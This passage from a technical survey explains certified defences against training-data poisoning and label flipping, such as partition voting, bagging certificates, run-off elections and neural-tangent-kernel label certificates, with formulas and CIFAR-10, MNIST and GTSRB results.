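| Dataset | k | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median radius (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
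| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 |
| GTSRB | 200 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the shared features. With 1,000 parts, each DPA base model is trained on only 50 images and has an accuracy of 23.20%. Each SS-DPA base model also has only 50 labels, but its features come from all 50,000 images, and its accuracy is 75.83%. The defender can therefore use many more parts while the base models still mostly agree. A smaller gain comes from counting a flipped label as one change instead of two, since the flip never moves the image to another part.

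Some of the medians are at the limit set by k. The entries of 25 for 50 parts are one higher than the radius of a typical image. A unanimous vote of 50 has a radius of 24 unless the winning class has the lowest index, because changing 25 votes can produce a tie with a lower-numbered class, which then wins. These entries must therefore be the attack size at which certified accuracy drops below 50%, and the other medians may follow the same convention.

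The larger radii hold only against a much weaker attacker. An SS-DPA radius of 392 label flips does not cover even one inserted or altered image, because all the base models share the same features.

Labels can also be too scarce to divide. Gosch and colleagues studied Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers in seven classes, with training labels for 843 of the papers. With 80 parts, each base model had about ten labels, and the vote's clean accuracy was about 40%, compared with about 79% for one model trained on everything. They then let each base model extend its own labels, first by spreading them to linked papers and then by adding the model's most confident predictions, which raised accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The proof still holds because each model's guesses come only from its own labels and from data that the attacker cannot change.

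Both methods compute the radius as if a single flipped label could change a base model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips each base model can withstand, which they can do for mathematical models of very wide neural networks. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median radius of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Finer splitting therefore does not always give a larger radius, at least when the base models are themselves robust. However, 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi had reached with linear classifiers on features from the same kind of network.

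### Certificates from random label noise

Rosenfeld and colleagues certified predictions against label flips a few months before SS-DPA, without dividing the data. Their method uses randomized smoothing, which adds noise and predicts the most likely output. With two classes, the method predicts the label that would result most often from flipping each training label independently with probability q, training a classifier on the noisy labels and classifying the input x. Let p be that label's probability.

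An attacker who flips r labels changes the starting point for the noise. The noisy datasets that result are still similar to those the defender would have had otherwise, because random flips can undo or imitate the attacker's. A standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes to r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) here. A general theorem says that the most likely label cannot change while this is at most ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))). Solving for r gives the certificate:

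r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

Suppose p = 0.99. With q = 0.4, the bound is 19.9, so the radius is 19 flips. With q = 0.1, the bound is 0.9, so the radius is zero. To certify 19 flips at q = 0.1, the losing label would need a probability below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to establish by training classifiers on random draws of the labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a classifier simple enough to analyse on paper. It fits the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by regularised least squares on a fixed set of features. The score of x is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

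α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α_N y_N,

and the prediction is 1 if the score is at least ½. The weights depend on the features but not on the labels. Random flips therefore turn the score into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often such a sum strays far from its average, gives a guaranteed lower bound on p. Computing it takes one small optimisation per test image, and the certificate involves no randomness. A different calculation would certify about twice as many flips for the same p, but it can be expensive to prepare.

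More noise hides the attacker's label flips better but also obscures the true labels. On the task of telling ones from sevens, with 13,007 training digits, a noise level of q = 0.3 gave a certified accuracy of 94% at one flip and 41% at 2,000 flips. Raising q to 0.475 lowered the first figure to 73% and raised the second to 64%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' attacks on undefended networks show why such certificates are useful. On a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, they could change the prediction on more than 99% of test images with at most 23 label flips each, using methods they describe as rudimentary. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips.

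SS-DPA then roughly doubled the number of label flips tolerated on CIFAR-10. With both methods using SimCLR features, certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 flips for random label noise and at 392 for SS-DPA. SS-DPA also had higher clean accuracy, at 89% compared with about 72%. On MNIST the gap in tolerance looks even larger, with a median of 645 flips for SS-DPA and fewer than 200 for random label noise, but part of the gap arises because Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 components from a simple statistical method as features, while SS-DPA used a trained network.

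One likely reason for the advantage is that a missing label does less harm than a random one. When a classifier is trained on noisy labels, nothing marks which ones the noise has changed. An SS-DPA base model is trained on fewer labels, but the defender has not randomised any of them. Levine and Feizi had seen the same effect with test images. On ImageNet, their defence, which removed pixels, tolerated a median of 16 changed pixels, while a defence that replaced pixels with random values tolerated one.

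They also tried the most extreme partition, with a single label for each of the 13,007 base models, on the task of telling ones from sevens. First, they sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters by similarity. A base model gives the test image its own label if the test image is in the same cluster as the model's training image, and the opposite label otherwise. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction had a radius of 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. That radius corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551 on every test image. The radius can be this large because the clusters already separate the digits, and the vote only decides which cluster to call "one".

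## Voting over random subsamples

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) draws a random subsample for each base model, so a training example can appear in several subsamples or in none, whereas DPA assigns each example to one fixed part. Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to make predictions more accurate, and Biggio and colleagues proposed it in 2011 as a defence against poisoning, without a guarantee. Jia and colleagues provided a guarantee at about the same time as DPA appeared and published it at AAAI in 2021.

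In this version of bagging, each subsample consists of s examples drawn uniformly at random, with replacement, from the N training examples. A base model trains on the subsample and predicts a label for the input x. The prediction depends on the random subsample, so each label has some probability over all possible draws. Bagging predicts the most probable label.

Voting over random subsamples, or bagging, applies randomized smoothing to the training set. Rosenfeld and colleagues randomized the labels, whereas bagging randomizes which examples each model is trained on. The effect of an attack on bagging is easy to calculate because a subsample either contains a poisoned example or does not.

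The label probabilities also average over any randomness in training, so the defender does not need the fixed seeds, sorted data and exactly repeatable arithmetic that DPA's proof requires. The base models still must not share anything computed from the whole training set.

### The worst case for a given attack size

Suppose an attacker alters r of the N examples. A subsample avoids all of them with probability

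q = (1 − r/N)^s.

Subsamples that avoid the altered examples are as likely after the attack as before, and they produce the same predictions. The attacker may control the predictions from the rest, a share of 1 − q. In the worst case, all of these subsamples gave the winning label before the attack and give the runner-up afterwards. The winner's probability then falls from p₁ to p₁ − (1 − q), and the runner-up's rises from p₂ to p₂ + (1 − q). The winner stays ahead as long as p₁ − p₂ exceeds 2(1 − q).

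Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart, to prove a worst-case limit on how much poisoning can change the vote. The defender knows how often base models trained on subsamples of the original data predict the winning label, and needs to know how low that frequency could be on subsamples of the poisoned data. By the lemma, it is lowest when the winning label is concentrated on the subsamples whose probability the attack reduces most.

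The worst case assigns the winning label first to subsamples that contain the original version of an altered example, because these can no longer be drawn after the attack. Any probability still needed to reach p₁ comes from subsamples of unaltered examples. Subsamples with a poisoned example never get the winning label, because they could not be drawn before the attack and so contribute nothing to p₁. The order is reversed for the runner-up. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives the same bound without the lemma, by adding up the probabilities of clean and poisoned subsamples separately.

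Insertions and deletions also change the size of the dataset, which gives them different formulas. Write g for the probability gap p₁ − p₂. The prediction stays the same for every r that satisfies the matching condition:

| Attack | Condition | Radius for N = 60,000, s = 100, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations only | r < N(1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)) | 357 |
| Insertions only | r < N((1 + g)^(1/s) − 1) | 386 |
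| Deletions only | r < N(1 − (1 − g)^(1/s)) | 1,365 |

Deletions do the least harm because they remove votes for the winner but don't let the attacker write any content. An attacker who can mix all three kinds of change does the most harm by making only alterations, so the general radius is also 357. An altered example counts as one change here.

In this example, suppose the top two labels have probabilities of 95% and 5%. With 357 altered examples, 44.94% of subsamples contain at least one of them. In the worst case, all of those subsamples switch from the top label to the runner-up, and the top label leads by 50.06% to 49.94%. One more alteration could put the runner-up ahead.

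The general stability inequality, r < lead/(2b), would certify only 270 alterations. Here b is the fraction of subsamples that one altered example affects, about 1/600. The inequality multiplies b by r, so it counts a subsample with two altered examples twice, while the exact formula counts it once.

The subsample size also limits the radius. Even if every possible subsample gave the same label (g = 1), the radius would be 414 alterations, or roughly 0.69 × N/s.

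### What tightness means here

Jia and colleagues also prove that their radius is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger one without making assumptions about the base learning algorithm. For any attack size above the radius, they construct an algorithm that has the same two label probabilities on the original data, and a poisoned dataset on which the winning label loses or ties. (The proof ignores a tiny rounding error and requires that the other classes can absorb the remaining probability without overtaking the runner-up.)

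The constructed algorithm is contrived. It predicts the winner on every subsample containing an example that the attacker will replace, and the runner-up on every subsample containing a replacement. A single digit is unlikely to determine the prediction of a network trained on 100 digits so consistently. So although the theorem limits what a defender can prove from the two probabilities alone, an attacker may need many more changes in practice. A defender who knows more about the base models can sometimes prove more, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues did for partition votes under label flips.

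Chen and colleagues describe their radius as tighter than Jia and colleagues' because it omits two rounding terms. Each term is smaller than 1/N^s, which is about 10^−478 in the example above, so the improvement has no practical effect.

### Estimating the probabilities

The example has 60,000^100 possible subsamples, too many to compute the label probabilities exactly. The defender instead trains k base models, each on its own random subsample, and counts their votes. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence interval around a proportion, then turns the counts into a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. The defender uses the difference between these bounds as g. If the lower bound is not above the upper bound, the defender abstains.

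The bounds can be wrong if the random subsamples are unrepresentative. Jia and colleagues allow a probability of 0.001 that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, they divide that probability by 100,000, so each bound may fail with probability 10^−8.

If all 1,000 base models vote for the same label, the lower bound on p₁ is the value whose thousandth power is 10^−8, or about 0.982. The upper bound on p₂ is then 0.018, so the gap is 0.963 instead of 1, and the radius falls from 414 to 393 alterations. The permitted failure probability matters less than the number of base models. Certifying a single image instead of 10,000 would raise the radius only to 403, which fits the finding by Jia and colleagues that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to that probability.

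The guarantee applies to the label that is most probable over all possible draws, which is not always the label that a finite vote returns. In the example with 357 alterations, the attack could shrink the winner's lead to 0.12 percentage points. Training 1,000 new base models on the poisoned data would be too few to detect such a small lead reliably, so the defender would almost always have to abstain, even though the attack was within the certified radius.

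### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 base models on 100 images each. Certified accuracy was 91.1% at 100 poisoned images (about 0.17% of the training set), where the attacker could insert, delete or alter images in any combination.

On the task of telling ones from sevens, bagging with subsamples of 50 had a certified accuracy of 96.95% at 50 poisoned images. Two earlier approaches, a certificate from differential privacy and one from random noise on pixels and labels, both had zero. The noise certificate does badly partly because it counts changed values, and each image has 784 pixels and a label, so it has to cover 785 changes for every image the attacker may rewrite. Both earlier methods also train every model on the full dataset, which makes them slower than bagging.

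Very small subsamples work on this easy task. Chen and colleagues used subsamples of only ten images and certified some predictions against more than 850 poisoned images, about 6.6% of the training set. A subsample this small can easily be unbalanced, with eight 1s and two 7s, for example, and the base model then tends to predict the more common digit. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving both classes equal weight in training.

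The method of drawing the subsamples made little difference. Certified accuracy reached zero at 855 poisoned images when sampling without replacement, at 857 with replacement, and at 868 when each image was included independently with a fixed probability. On the full MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10, the three schemes performed almost identically. Adding trusted examples to every subsample made more difference. If the defender knows that some examples are clean, every base model can train on all of them, and only the suspect examples need random selection. This raised certified accuracy at every attack size, with the largest gains for small subsamples.

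Photographs need larger subsamples, which lowers the maximum certified radius. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used 500 images per base model. By their formula, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies robustness to only 65 altered images, or 0.13% of the training set. In a second experiment, they used Inception-v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, to turn the images into features. Each base model could then learn from 100 images, which raises the maximum radius to 327 images, and certified accuracy improved substantially. They assumed that the pretrained network had not been poisoned.

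### Random subsamples and disjoint parts

Splitting 60,000 examples into 600 disjoint parts gives each base model about 100 examples, as in the bagging example. The table compares the certified radii when both methods produce the same vote shares. The last column allows for estimation error, with the same failure probability as before.

| Winner and runner-up | Change | 600 disjoint parts | Bagging, exact probabilities | Bagging, estimated from 600 models |
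|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Insertions | 300 | 417 | 398 |
| 100% and 0% | Alterations | 150 | 414 | 379 |
| 70% and 20% | Insertions | 150 | 243 | 151 |
| 70% and 20% | Alterations | 75 | 172 | 92 |

(The radii for disjoint parts can be one lower, depending on how the vote breaks ties.)

When the base models vote unanimously, an attacker has to control half of them to change the prediction. In the disjoint design, 300 inserted examples can do this by landing in 300 different parts, exactly half of the total. With random subsamples, some contain two or more of the 300 insertions, so only 39% contain any. The attacker needs 418 insertions to reach half of the subsamples, so the prediction is safe against up to 417.

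Two other effects increase the difference. An attacker who knows DPA's hash function can send each inserted example to a part that votes for the winner. With bagging, inserted examples enter subsamples at random, including some that already vote for the runner-up. Altering examples favours bagging even more, because the original and altered versions can belong to two different parts under DPA, while in bagging the altered version only takes the original's place.

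Levine and Feizi argued that using disjoint parts instead of random subsamples has little downside. In their example, 200 of 60,000 labels are flipped and each base model uses 50 labels. Random selection exposes 15.4% of the base models to a flipped label, and disjoint parts expose at most 16.7%. The difference is small because 200 flips spread over 1,200 parts seldom fall in the same part. It grows as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of parts.

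Estimating the vote shares removes much of bagging's advantage, especially when the vote is divided. With a 70% to 20% vote, it reduces the radius from 243 insertions to 151, almost the same as for disjoint parts. Training 10,000 base models would raise the radius to about 220 but take nearly 17 times the training compute. The partition certificate needs only its 600 models, and it has no failure probability because those models are the whole ensemble.

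With few base models, disjoint parts give much higher certified accuracy than bagging. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the two certificates on CIFAR-10 in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, using 100 base models with about 500 images each. At an attack size of five, certified accuracy was 13.95% for bagging and 53.96% for disjoint parts. Alterations count double for disjoint parts, so if all five changes are alterations, the second figure drops to 45.71%. Bagging's figure is low because even 100 unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 0.83 on the winner's probability.

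Levine and Feizi report larger median radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than bagging, but the two methods count alterations differently. Their best MNIST median, 509, certifies robustness to only 254 altered images.

A defender could avoid estimation by treating the random subsamples as fixed and certifying the finite vote directly. When Chen and colleagues did this with the same 100 base models, certified accuracy was 18.76% at an attack size of five and zero at ten. Each image is in one subsample on average, but by chance roughly 25 of the 50,000 images are in six or more. An attacker who alters ten well-chosen images can therefore affect more than half of the base models. The probabilistic certificate still gave 10.50% at an attack size of ten because it averages over all possible draws, which gives every image equal influence.

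## Larger radii from the same partitions

DPA computes each radius from the vote counts alone, so its proof assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned example reaches a base model that voted for the winner and changes that model's vote by itself. The proof also uses only each model's first choice and allows the attacker a separate attack for each test input. Later methods relax these assumptions one at a time. Some need no more training than DPA, while others need many times as much.

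### Reusing each example in several base models

In DPA, a poisoned example in the worst possible part cuts the winner's lead by two votes. Wang and colleagues reduce this damage with Finite Aggregation, which trains several base models on each example, and these models may disagree.

The method has a second parameter, d. A hash function splits the training set into kd small parts, and a fixed rule assigns each small part to d of the kd base models. Each base model trains on d small parts, which together contain N/k examples on average, the same as in DPA with k parts. One example affects d of the kd votes, the same share as in DPA. With d = 1, the two methods are identical.

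The gain comes from looking at which votes an example can affect. Let c be the winning class and c′ a rival. If the attacker takes over a base model that voted for c and makes it vote for c′, the lead shrinks by two. Taking over a model that voted for a third class shrinks the lead by one, and a model that already votes for c′ offers nothing. The damage score of a small part is the total of these numbers over the d models that use it. An attacker who inserts or deletes r examples reaches at most r small parts, so the prediction stays the same if, for every rival c′,

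sum of the r largest damage scores ≤ n_c − n_c′ − [c′ < c].

With DPA's assumptions, every small part would have the highest possible score, 2d.

Suppose six DPA base models cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can change a "cat" vote to a "dog" vote, which gives a 2 to 2 tie. Suppose instead that Finite Aggregation with d = 2 trains 12 base models that vote in the same proportions, six for "cat" and two for each of the others, and that no small part feeds two models that both vote "cat". One poisoned example can then remove at most one "cat" vote and add at most two "dog" votes, so "cat" still wins 5 to 4.

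The radius grows only when the models that share a small part disagree. If all d of them vote for the winner, that part has the full score of 2d. The votes with the largest radii are near-unanimous, so they gain little. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy rose from 46.44% to 50.31% at an attack size of 10, but only from 19.36% to 19.93% at 20. The largest gains on the other datasets were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 4.77 on GTSRB.

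Wang and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same base models, to separate the effect of the better bound from that of training more models. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the new bound raised the radius of 38% of test images, by an average of 1.18. On MNIST with k = 1,200, it raised the radius of 58% of images, by an average of 17.9. The accuracy of the base models and of the vote barely changed, since each model is still trained on the same amount of data.

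The larger radii require d times as much training. With d = 32, the 50 base models become 1,600, and all of them must run for every prediction.

Finite Aggregation also connects DPA to bagging. If d grew without limit and the hash functions were random, each example would enter each base model's training set independently with probability 1/k, which is one of the sampling schemes for bagging. Unlike the bagging certificate, the Finite Aggregation certificate uses exact vote counts from a fixed set of models, so it has no failure probability.

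### A run-off between the top two classes

In DPA, a base model that votes for neither of the two leading classes doesn't widen the gap between them, even though its scores show which of the two it ranks higher. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores to hold a second round. In the first round, each base model votes for its top class as usual. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the two classes with the most first-round votes it scores higher.

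Suppose 11 base models cast five votes for "cat", three for "dog", two for "deer" and one for "ship", and ties go to the class that comes first in the alphabet. In an ordinary vote, one change can produce a 4 to 4 tie, which "cat" wins, but two changes can make "dog" win, so the radius is one. If the three models that voted for "deer" or "ship" all score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the run-off by 8 to 3, and the attacker needs three changes to reverse that result.

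The certificate must also cover attacks on the first round. An attacker can keep "cat" out of the run-off by making two other classes overtake it. Each vote moved from "cat" to one of these classes cuts the gap to that class by two and the gap to the other by one. A dynamic program, which builds up its solution from smaller gaps, finds the fewest changes that close both gaps. In this example, that number is three for any pair that includes "dog" or "deer", and at least three for every other pair.

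Alternatively, the attacker can make a third class overtake "dog" in the first round and then beat "cat" in the run-off. The same changed votes may count towards both steps, so the proof uses the larger of the two numbers of changes required instead of their sum. If "cat" beats every other class by at least 8 to 3 in a direct comparison, this route also takes at least three changes. The radius of the run-off is therefore two, compared with one for the ordinary vote.

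A run-off can also reduce the radius. Suppose the three models that voted for "dog" score "deer" above "cat", so that "cat" would beat "deer" 6 to 5. If the attacker changes one "cat" vote to "deer", then "deer" ties with "dog" for second place, enters the run-off on the tie-break and wins it 6 to 5. The radius is therefore zero, although it would still be one under the ordinary vote.

Gains are more common than losses in practice, especially for large attacks. Adding a run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy on MNIST with 1,200 parts from 32.42% to 37.15% at an attack size of 500. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, it raised certified accuracy from 18.99% to 23.16% at an attack size of 40. For small attacks, certified accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to a small loss of clean accuracy, because the second round counts models whose scores are unreliable for the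 input.

The run-off needs no extra training, so it takes much less computation than Finite Aggregation. For CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training the base models took about three hours on one GPU, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. The two methods can also be combined.

Rezaei and colleagues obtained their largest radii with a further change that an anonymous reviewer had suggested. In this "boosted" DPA, the defender trains several copies of a network on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores. Each part's copies cast one vote together, so one poisoned example still changes at most one vote and DPA's proof applies unchanged. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, counting an altered image as two changes.

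| Method | Networks trained | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32, with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA, 16 copies | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 39.29% | 25.97% |
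| Boosted DPA, 32 copies | 1,600 | 65.77% | 60.89% | 55.53% | 46.95% |
| Boosted DPA, 32 copies, with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

Rezaei and colleagues report that boosted DPA with a run-off improves certified accuracy over Finite Aggregation by about 12 to 27 percentage points. The upper figure comes from the last column, where certified accuracy rises from 19.93% to 47.61%. Boosting accounts for almost all of that difference, and the run-off adds only 0.66 points. Across their experiments, the run-off added at most 3.70 points to boosted DPA.

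The 27-point figure also depends on a surprising jump on CIFAR-10, where going from 16 copies to 32 raised certified accuracy at r = 20 by 21 points. On GTSRB with 50 parts, the same increase in copies raised it by only 0.3 points at r = 22. Averaging more copies should bring diminishing returns, so something else may have changed between the two CIFAR-10 runs. If the result holds, it roughly doubles DPA's median radius of nine on CIFAR-10, since certified accuracy is still 51.83% at an attack size of 18.

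### One attack for the whole test set

Certified accuracy allows a separate attack for each test input, so it can understate how much accuracy remains under any single attack. Chen and colleagues, in their work on the collective robustness of bagging, calculate the largest number of test predictions that one attack can change.

Suppose five base models classify three inputs into two classes. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about the first input, models 3, 4 and 5 about the second, and models 1, 2 and 4 about the third. Each input has a correct majority of 3 to 2, which changing one vote can overturn, so no input has an individual certificate at an attack size of one. But no model is right about all three inputs, so an attacker who controls one model can overturn at most two predictions. The collective certificate therefore guarantees an accuracy of one third, while counting individual certificates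 gives zero.

For a real test set, Chen and colleagues write the attacker's choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. With disjoint parts, each base model has one variable, which is 1 if the attacker takes over that model and 0 if not. At most r variables can equal 1, and an altered example counts as two towards this limit. The objective is to change as many predictions as possible.

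This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. On two tabular datasets with two classes and 10,000 test inputs each, a commercial solver found the exact answer within about 100 seconds. It ran out of time on image datasets with ten classes. A solver that stops early still gives a valid upper limit on the damage, but the limit may be loose.

Chen and colleagues got better results by dividing the test set into small groups and solving each group separately. The sum of the worst damage in each group is a valid upper limit on the total damage. It never understates the total because it lets the attacker use a different attack on each group. With one test point per group, the method is the same as counting individual certificates.

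On CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint parts and an attack size of ten, individual certificates guaranteed an accuracy of 47.05%. Solving for the whole test set within the time limit raised this to 48.48%, and solving in groups raised it to 51.13%. The base models and their votes are the same in all three cases, so the gain of about four points comes from the calculation alone.

Like other bounds on overall accuracy, a collective certificate doesn't identify which predictions survive.

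The same paper introduces hash bagging, a deterministic replacement for random subsampling that prevents any example from landing in many subsamples by chance. Hash bagging splits the data into N/s disjoint parts of about s examples each and trains a base model on each part. If the defender wants more than N/s models, further hash functions split the whole dataset again, each in a different way. Each example appears exactly once in every complete split.

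With 50,000 examples and s = 5,000, one split gives ten base models, and five splits give 50. An inserted example can affect one model in each split, or five of the 50, which is the same proportion as one in ten. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. On a banking dataset, going from 20 models to 40 with subsamples of the same size left the guarantees roughly unchanged. For a given subsample size, robustness was highest with exactly one complete split, which is DPA. Hash bagging lets the defender choose s and k freely and is far more robust than fixed random subsamples, but it does not improve on DPA's radii when one split provides enough models.

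### How many flips each base model withstands

All of these methods assume that changing one training example is enough to change a base model's vote. For label flips only, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote. In their method, ScaLabelCert finds this number for a single model, and EnsembleCert combines the numbers into a radius for the ensemble's vote.

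The second component is easier to explain first. In the earlier vote of 8 to 3 for "cat" over "dog", the ordinary radius is two because the attacker must change three "cat" votes. Now suppose the defender knows that the eight "cat" models would switch after 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 9 flips in their own parts. The attack with the fewest flips targets the first three models and needs 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 flips, so the radius is seven.

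Moving a vote from the winner to a rival closes the gap between them by two. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the rival. Each of these moves closes the gap by only one but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination that closes the gap with the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem. Dynamic programming solves it in time proportional to k² for each rival class, while trying every combination would take exponential time.

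ScaLabelCert relies on a theoretical result about very wide neural networks. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to a simpler method, either kernel regression or a support vector machine depending on the loss function. Both methods compare the test input with each training example, using the neural tangent kernel to measure similarity. This kernel reflects how much a training step on one input would change the network's output on another.

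For two classes, coded as +1 and −1, the score of a test input is then a sum over the training examples, where each term is an example's label multiplied by a weight. If the weights do not depend on the labels, flipping a label only reverses the sign of its term. The best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the prediction. Suppose six terms contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1 in favour of the predicted class, for a total of 10. Flipping one label with a contribution of 3 lowers the total to 4, and flipping the other lowers it to −2. The prediction changes only after two flips, so the radius is one. Sorting the contributions gives the exact radius quickly, even with tens of thousands of examples.

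The weights in kernel regression never depend on the labels, but those in a support vector machine normally do, because training determines how much each example counts. Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this dependence by setting the penalty for training errors so low that every example counts equally. The classifier is then a vote among all the training labels, weighted by similarity.

The equivalence is exact only at infinite width. For a finite network, the difference in output shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, so the certificate is approximate. The experiments also use simple networks. For CIFAR-10, the certified model has one hidden layer with no non-linear activation, and its inputs are the SimCLR features that Levine and Feizi used.

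### When more parts do not help

Mohgaonkar and colleagues used these tools to test the belief that more parts bring more robustness. Their main result is that ten parts withstand up to 26.5% more label flips on CIFAR-10 than 1,000 parts. This figure compares the medians reported earlier, 219 flips for ten parts and 173 for 1,000. Each median covers only correctly classified images, so it is higher than a median over the whole test set.

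The result depends on how stable the base models are. They use kernel regression with a strong regularisation penalty, λ = 100, which limits the influence of each label. On MNIST with strong regularisation, the median radius was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. At λ = 0.01, a few flips can change a base model's vote however many examples it has, and the median radius rises almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reverses somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

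This is because splitting the data makes each vote depend on fewer labels, and so easier to flip, but also increases the number of votes the attacker has to flip. The second effect dominates when the base models are fragile, but if they are already stable, splitting mainly loses that stability. With the support vector machine on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the median hardly changed as the number of parts grew, until flipping a single label was enough to change a base model's vote.

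A single model trained on all the data did even better in several comparisons. On CIFAR-10, an unpartitioned support vector machine had some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. A vote of 1,000 base models cannot certify more than about 500 flips if one flip can change a vote. In telling ones from sevens, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the attack size where the best ensemble's accuracy had dropped to zero.

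These comparisons show that the number of parts is a poor guide to robustness unless one also knows how easily the base models change their votes. They hold the type of base model fixed, so they do not show that a vote over ten parts beats the best vote over 1,000.

Certification takes longer than counting votes. On CIFAR-10, it averaged about five seconds per test image with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500. Using fewer parts saves time on certification as well as on training.

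EnsembleCert could in principle cover attacks that slightly alter the content of images if someone could calculate how many such changes each base model withstands. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe efficient certificates of that kind as an open problem.

### Certificates for a single training run

A defender who doesn't want to train an ensemble needs a certificate for a single model. For label flips, ScaLabelCert provides one for very wide networks. It builds on LabelCert, which several of the same researchers published in 2025 and which does not need the low error penalty.

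LabelCert has to search over both the attacker's choice of labels and the support vector machine that training would produce from those labels. Training solves a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. LabelCert adds these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints, which gives a mixed-integer linear program with whole-number variables for the labels and continuous ones for the trained weights. Solving the program determines whether any r label flips can change the prediction. The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred training examples, far fewer than MNIST or CIFAR-10 contains.

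Bounding the whole course of training covers more kinds of attack but gives up exactness. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this with abstract gradient training, which represents the reachable weights with one interval per weight. Each interval initially contains only the weight's starting value. At each training step, the method bounds the gradient over all the weights in the current intervals and everything the attacker could have done to the current batch. It then widens the intervals to cover every possible update.

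If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the defender also has to clip gradients to limit the size of each example's contribution to training. Otherwise one extreme example could move the weights without limit. If the attacker can make only bounded changes to existing examples, the training procedure doesn't need to change.

The intervals can grow quickly. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.1, and clipping keeps every example's gradient for a given weight between −1 and 1. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.02, and the weight by at most 0.002. Any batch could be poisoned, so the method allows for this change at every step. After 1,000 steps, the interval could extend by 2 in each direction from this effect alone. It can widen further because the gradients of clean examples depend on weights that are themselves uncertain.

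The calculation also overstates what an attacker can do. For each weight, it assumes the poisoned examples that would move that weight furthest, but a real attacker must use the same examples for every weight. Sosnin and colleagues accept this because finding the exact range of the gradients is also NP-hard, and a loose interval still gives a valid certificate.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that for label flips the bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially with many classes, and that researchers had tested the method only on small fully connected networks. They compared the method with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10, using a single linear layer on SimCLR features and training for just two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert certified far more predictions at every clipping level they tried, although the two models were similar but not identical.

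The interval method can also supply the numbers EnsembleCert needs, so the defender can certify a vote among networks of finite width. The defender certifies each base model against one label flip, then two, and so on, and treats the first number at which the certificate fails as the number of flips needed to change that model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. It raised certified accuracy well above that of the standard label-flipping vote, but the repeated calculations took so much computation that they could split the training data into only a few parts.

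## Bounds from differential privacy

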